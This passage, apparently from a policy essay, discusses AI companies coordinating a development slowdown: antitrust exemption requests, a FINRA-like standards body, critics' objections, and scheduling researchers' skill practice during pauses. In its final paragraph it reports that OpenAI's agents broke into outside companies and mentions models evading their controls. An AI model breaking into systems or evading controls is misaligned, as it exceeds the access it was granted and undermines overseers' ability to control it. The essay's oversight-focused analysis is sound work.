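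On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement. They cited the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and wouldn't object to companies requesting an exemption.

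Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Congress seems unlikely to grant much more. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the Trump administration dismissed a broader request from AI companies as "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

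Official guidance looks more achievable. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have been consulting on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most antitrust experts surveyed in November opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Companies could request one for a practice standard, though Felstead notes that state attorneys general aren't bound by federal enforcement decisions.

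One of the experts thought a standards organisation might deal with safety under existing law. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing one that would test models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. Brokers who miss FINRA's yearly training can't do business until they complete it. FINRA can enforce this because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join and a government agency supervises FINRA. A body with the same power over AI reviewers would amount to a mandate run by the industry.

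### The case against coordination

Critics of the September proposals think safety is a pretext. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". One expert in the Chamber's survey pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A practice standard could easily become anticompetitive too. For example, the largest companies could require every developer to keep 200 qualified reviewers, which a company with 100 researchers could not do.

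Companies could also agree on too little practice. If the leading five settled on two hours a quarter, none would have much reason to offer more, and each could tell regulators that it met the industry standard. Without an agreement, a company might try to attract staff or reassure customers by offering more practice than its rivals.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists three other objections to the July letter: that it was virtue signalling, that it was naive about China, and that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. It finds merit in all three. The objection about China matters less for the sample programme than for a pause, because a foreign rival would gain only about a day a year. The last objection applies more strongly to practice than to a pause, because a company can give 200 people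 18 hours a quarter without anyone's permission, while pausing alone could lose it its place in the market.

Companies could use talk of coordination as an excuse for not keeping their researchers in practice. Anthropic was speeding up its own development even as Amodei called for a slowdown. That is consistent with offering to slow down only if others do, but it also shows that such an offer commits a company to little until its rivals accept.

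### Practice during a slowdown

A general slowdown could reduce the research time lost to practice, depending on what it limited. If companies had less computing power for experiments, researchers would spend more of each research cycle waiting for results and could practise in the meantime. In the earlier model, that could cut the time lost to half a day's practice a week from 14 days a year to 3. If the rules restricted how much work agents could do, researchers would get some of their practice by doing that work themselves.

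A pause with a known end date might help less. Companies couldn't train new models, but their researchers could plan and code the next experiments, so an hour spent practising would still delay the restart. Managers might even want the planning done faster, because every rival would be preparing to restart on the same day.

Fist and colleagues propose a more selective slowdown. The government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, it would encourage companies to move people and computing power into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Fist and colleagues expect that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Researchers' time would still be valuable under this plan, and some of the hours they spent on practice would be taken from safety research.

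Companies don't have to wait for an agreed slowdown to find times when practice would delay research less. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into the outside companies in July, according to Axios. Some of its researchers could have used the pause to trace the agents' actions without AI help, which would have been realistic practice at finding out how a model evades its controls. Incidents are too irregular to maintain skills on their own, but a company could decide in advance that its reviewers will practise whenever training stops.
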